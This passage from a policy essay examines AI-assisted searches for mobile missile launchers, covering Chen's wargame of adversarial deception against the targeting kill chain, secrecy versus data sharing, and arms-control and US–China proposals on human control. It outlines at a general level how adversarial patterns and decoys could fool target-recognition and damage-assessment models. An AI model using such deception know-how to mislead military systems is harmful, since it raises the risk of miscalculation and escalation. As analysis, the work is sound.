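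Other provisions in the draft would better address that kind of error. Covered systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The testing office would have to check that systems work against "adaptive adversaries". The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

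The public text of the June memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It protects the chain of command and holds commanders responsible for how they use AI, but holding them responsible doesn't help them determine whether the list of targets is complete.

### Chinese and Russian approaches to countering AI

Chen, whose wargame assumed that adversarial examples work, also describes how they might disrupt each step of the American "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The total time for an attack is the sum of the times for these six steps. AI shortens it by speeding up the steps that involve large amounts of data, and deception lengthens it again.

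Some of Chen's work applies well to a launcher search. In Chen's game, deception increased the time needed to locate the target from 1 second to 705 seconds. The target was an airfield, which can't move, but a launcher traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could cover almost 8 kilometers in that time. Chen also suggests misleading the AI that assesses the results of an attack. This would help a launcher crew if the searching side's AI counted their surviving launcher as destroyed.

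Other parts of Chen's argument are less convincing. Chen expects a pattern that enters through a sensor to disrupt every AI program that later handles the data. A pattern designed to fool an image classifier could make it pass on a wrong label, but there is no obvious reason the pattern would also fool a different program that ranks targets by priority. Chen also gives AI no significant role in tracking, although modern searches for launchers depend on software to link detections.

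The paper, from a Chinese aviation institute, and the radar experiments at Fudan University and the National University of Defense Technology don't establish what China's military would do. They do show that Chinese researchers understand the methods, and the fears for China's missiles expressed in military studies show a motive. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. His remarks are evidence of high-level attention to AI in war, but only weak evidence of plans to deceive an opponent's models.

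The tires on Russian bombers at Engels are evidence of what Russia does in practice, but they don't show whether its doctrine treats AI as a target in its own right.

### What planners can do about it

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect model parameters and training data first, because each piece of information an attacker lacks makes an attack harder. Their test suggests that this helps only modestly, since even the black-box attack left the target model nearly useless. They acknowledge in a note that planners should weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against its benefits.

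That drawback is larger than it looks, because the people building a model to find missile launchers are short of images and would benefit from sharing data across agencies. The June memorandum orders defense and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of AI data and models within 120 days. The January strategy lets the Pentagon's AI office release any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and requires anyone who refuses the office's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. More sharing would probably produce a better model, but it would also give a spy more places to steal it from.

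The model's output may need even more protection than its design. A rival that learned which of its launchers the model had found could keep only the disguises that worked. Planners would therefore want to restrict access to the record of detections and avoid moving drones or satellites in ways that reveal what the model has found.

Planners can also treat each detection as a lead that analysts have to confirm. This protects against decoys and misidentified trucks, but confirming every item on a list doesn't show that the list is complete. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate that a rival has between 95 and 105 launchers, and analysts have confirmed 100. If that estimate is right, up to five launchers could still be missing from the list. But the prewar estimate of 36 Iraqi launchers in 1991 was too low, so a planner shouldn't assume that the true number falls within the range.

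Planners on the side hiding its missiles must decide whether a promising disguise can replace other protection. Relying on an untested disguise would be reckless. They could fit it to some launchers and still build the tunnels, submarines or extra missiles they would need if it failed, though a state like North Korea can't afford every kind of weapon.

To be cautious, the searching side should plan as if the enemy's disguise works, and the hiding side should plan as if its own disguise fails. This makes a disarming strike less likely, but it also gives the searching side a reason to buy more sensors and the hiding side a reason to build more weapons. Even good planning can therefore produce an arms race unless the two sides agree on some limits.

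### Limits on tracking and interference

A state could promise not to track another state's mobile launchers, but the promise would be very hard to verify. The satellites used to track launchers also monitor ships, airfields and conventional forces, and a state can copy or hide a recognition model as easily as any other software. An inspector who could examine the model would also learn how to fool it, so the state using it would have a strong reason to refuse inspection.

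Arms control also depends on counting launchers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites. Article X also banned concealment that impeded verification, although it allowed shelters and existing concealment practices at missile bases. A pattern that made AI miscount launchers might have violated the spirit of that article, and perhaps its letter. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, 2026). China and North Korea were never parties to it.

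A new treaty could try to let rivals count each other's launchers without making them easier to track. For example, a state could park its launchers in the open on an agreed day and then disperse them. But each display would also give the rival clear, correctly labeled pictures for training its tracking model. If the state covered the launchers to hide their details, the rival might suspect it was counting decoys.

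Limits on warheads would be easier to verify than limits on AI, and they would indirectly protect the side hiding its missiles even if no one could check what the attacker's AI does. An attacker with few warheads can't barrage every road or strike every vehicle that its AI flags, so it needs the AI to recognize targets more accurately.

A ban on interfering with missile-warning systems has better prospects than a ban on tracking, because both sides gain from it in a crisis and the victim may notice a violation. The victim can record a jamming signal, but a cyberattack is harder to trace. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals for addressing cyberattacks that two scholars made in September 2026, in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

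Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments couldn't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. These proposals would reduce the risk that an AI starts a crisis by itself, but they wouldn't stop a person from ordering an attack on a warning system. As AsiaOne describes them, they also wouldn't limit the use of AI to look for launchers.

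Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If jamming meant to protect launchers accidentally disrupted a warning satellite, a call might keep the other side from mistaking the disruption for the start of a nuclear attack. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing US–China hotline about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. A nuclear warning may leave only minutes to act, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers won't talk until top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

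Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI than about traditional nuclear treaties. It accepts that AI changes quickly, that militaries want to keep their options open, and that private companies complicate any deal, but considers these obstacles "frequently overstated". It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years, and that commercial standards and testing methods are partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to secret programs. The argument about slow adoption is plausible for whole forces but less reassuring for a launcher-search model, which a small team could replace in an afternoon without changing anything a rival can see.

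A modest agreement might therefore cover testing instead of capabilities. Two states could promise to test their warning software against deception and to keep people checking its alarms. They would not have to reveal their models, but neither could be sure that the other had kept its promise.

After the US–China summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. As Bessent described it, the principle is broader than the one President Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed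 in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it concerns who makes the decision, so it would still allow each country to search for the other's launchers with AI and to deceive the AI that searches for its own.
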